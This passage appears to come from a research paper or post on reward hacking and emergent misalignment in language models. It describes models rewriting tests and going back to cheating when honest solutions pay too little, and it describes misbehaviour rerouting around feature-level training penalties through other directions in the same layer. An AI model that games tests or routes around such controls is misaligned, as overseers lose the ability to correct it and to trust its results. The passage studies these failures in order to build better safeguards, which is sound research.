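In the linear model, the optimizer can still exploit the error that remains after one direction is blocked. Suppose the blocked direction accounts for 90% of the squared length of the error gradient e and none of t, the gradient of true quality. If |t| = 1 and |e| = 3, as before, the remaining error has a length of 0.95. At the same distance from the start, exploitation falls from 2.85 to 0.65 and the gold gain rises from 0.32 to 0.73. But exploitation returns to 2.85 if the optimizer moves 4.4 times as far. The KL divergence then rises from 0.5 to 9.5 nats, so training still needs a KL budget.

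The clearest evidence of rerouting in a real network comes from supervised training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, produced emergent misalignment in an 8-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on narrow sets of bad advice. They identified 20 internal features in one layer that could both cause and reverse the wider misbehaviour, and added a training penalty for strengthening them. The penalty reduced the misbehaviour by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. The model still learned the bad advice almost as well, and incoherent answers rose by less than 3 percentage points. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also ran the control that Deng and colleagues lacked. Penalizing random features, or the features that had changed most, achieved either none of this reduction or only part of it.

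With longer training, the misbehaviour gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the blocked one, so changes to later layers weren't needed to get around the block. The misbehaviour disappeared when they replaced the blocked layer's activations with the original model's at each generated token. This meant the signal still passed through that layer, in directions the penalty didn't cover. A second search found new features there that could steer the misbehaviour, and penalizing them along with the original features kept it lower for longer.

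Allowing only a few directions should be harder to get around than forbidding a few, because it blocks every other direction. Deng and colleagues' version still leaves a gap, since it restricts each matrix's output directions but not its input directions. A matrix could learn to detect the planted answer and respond along an output direction that honest problem-solving also uses. More output directions make such a response easier to build, which may be why the policies with K = 5 and K = 10 began exploiting the planted answer before the one with K = 1.

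How strongly training pushes a policy towards an exploit also depends on how else the policy can earn reward. In Wu and Tang's experiments, both models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to solving problems, and returned to cheating when honest solutions earned too little. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating. Limiting how many correct answers could count towards each update made both models return to cheating sooner, and tighter limits had a stronger effect. A restriction that blocks useful directions along with harmful ones could do the same, by making honest solutions earn less reward than an exploit that is still available.
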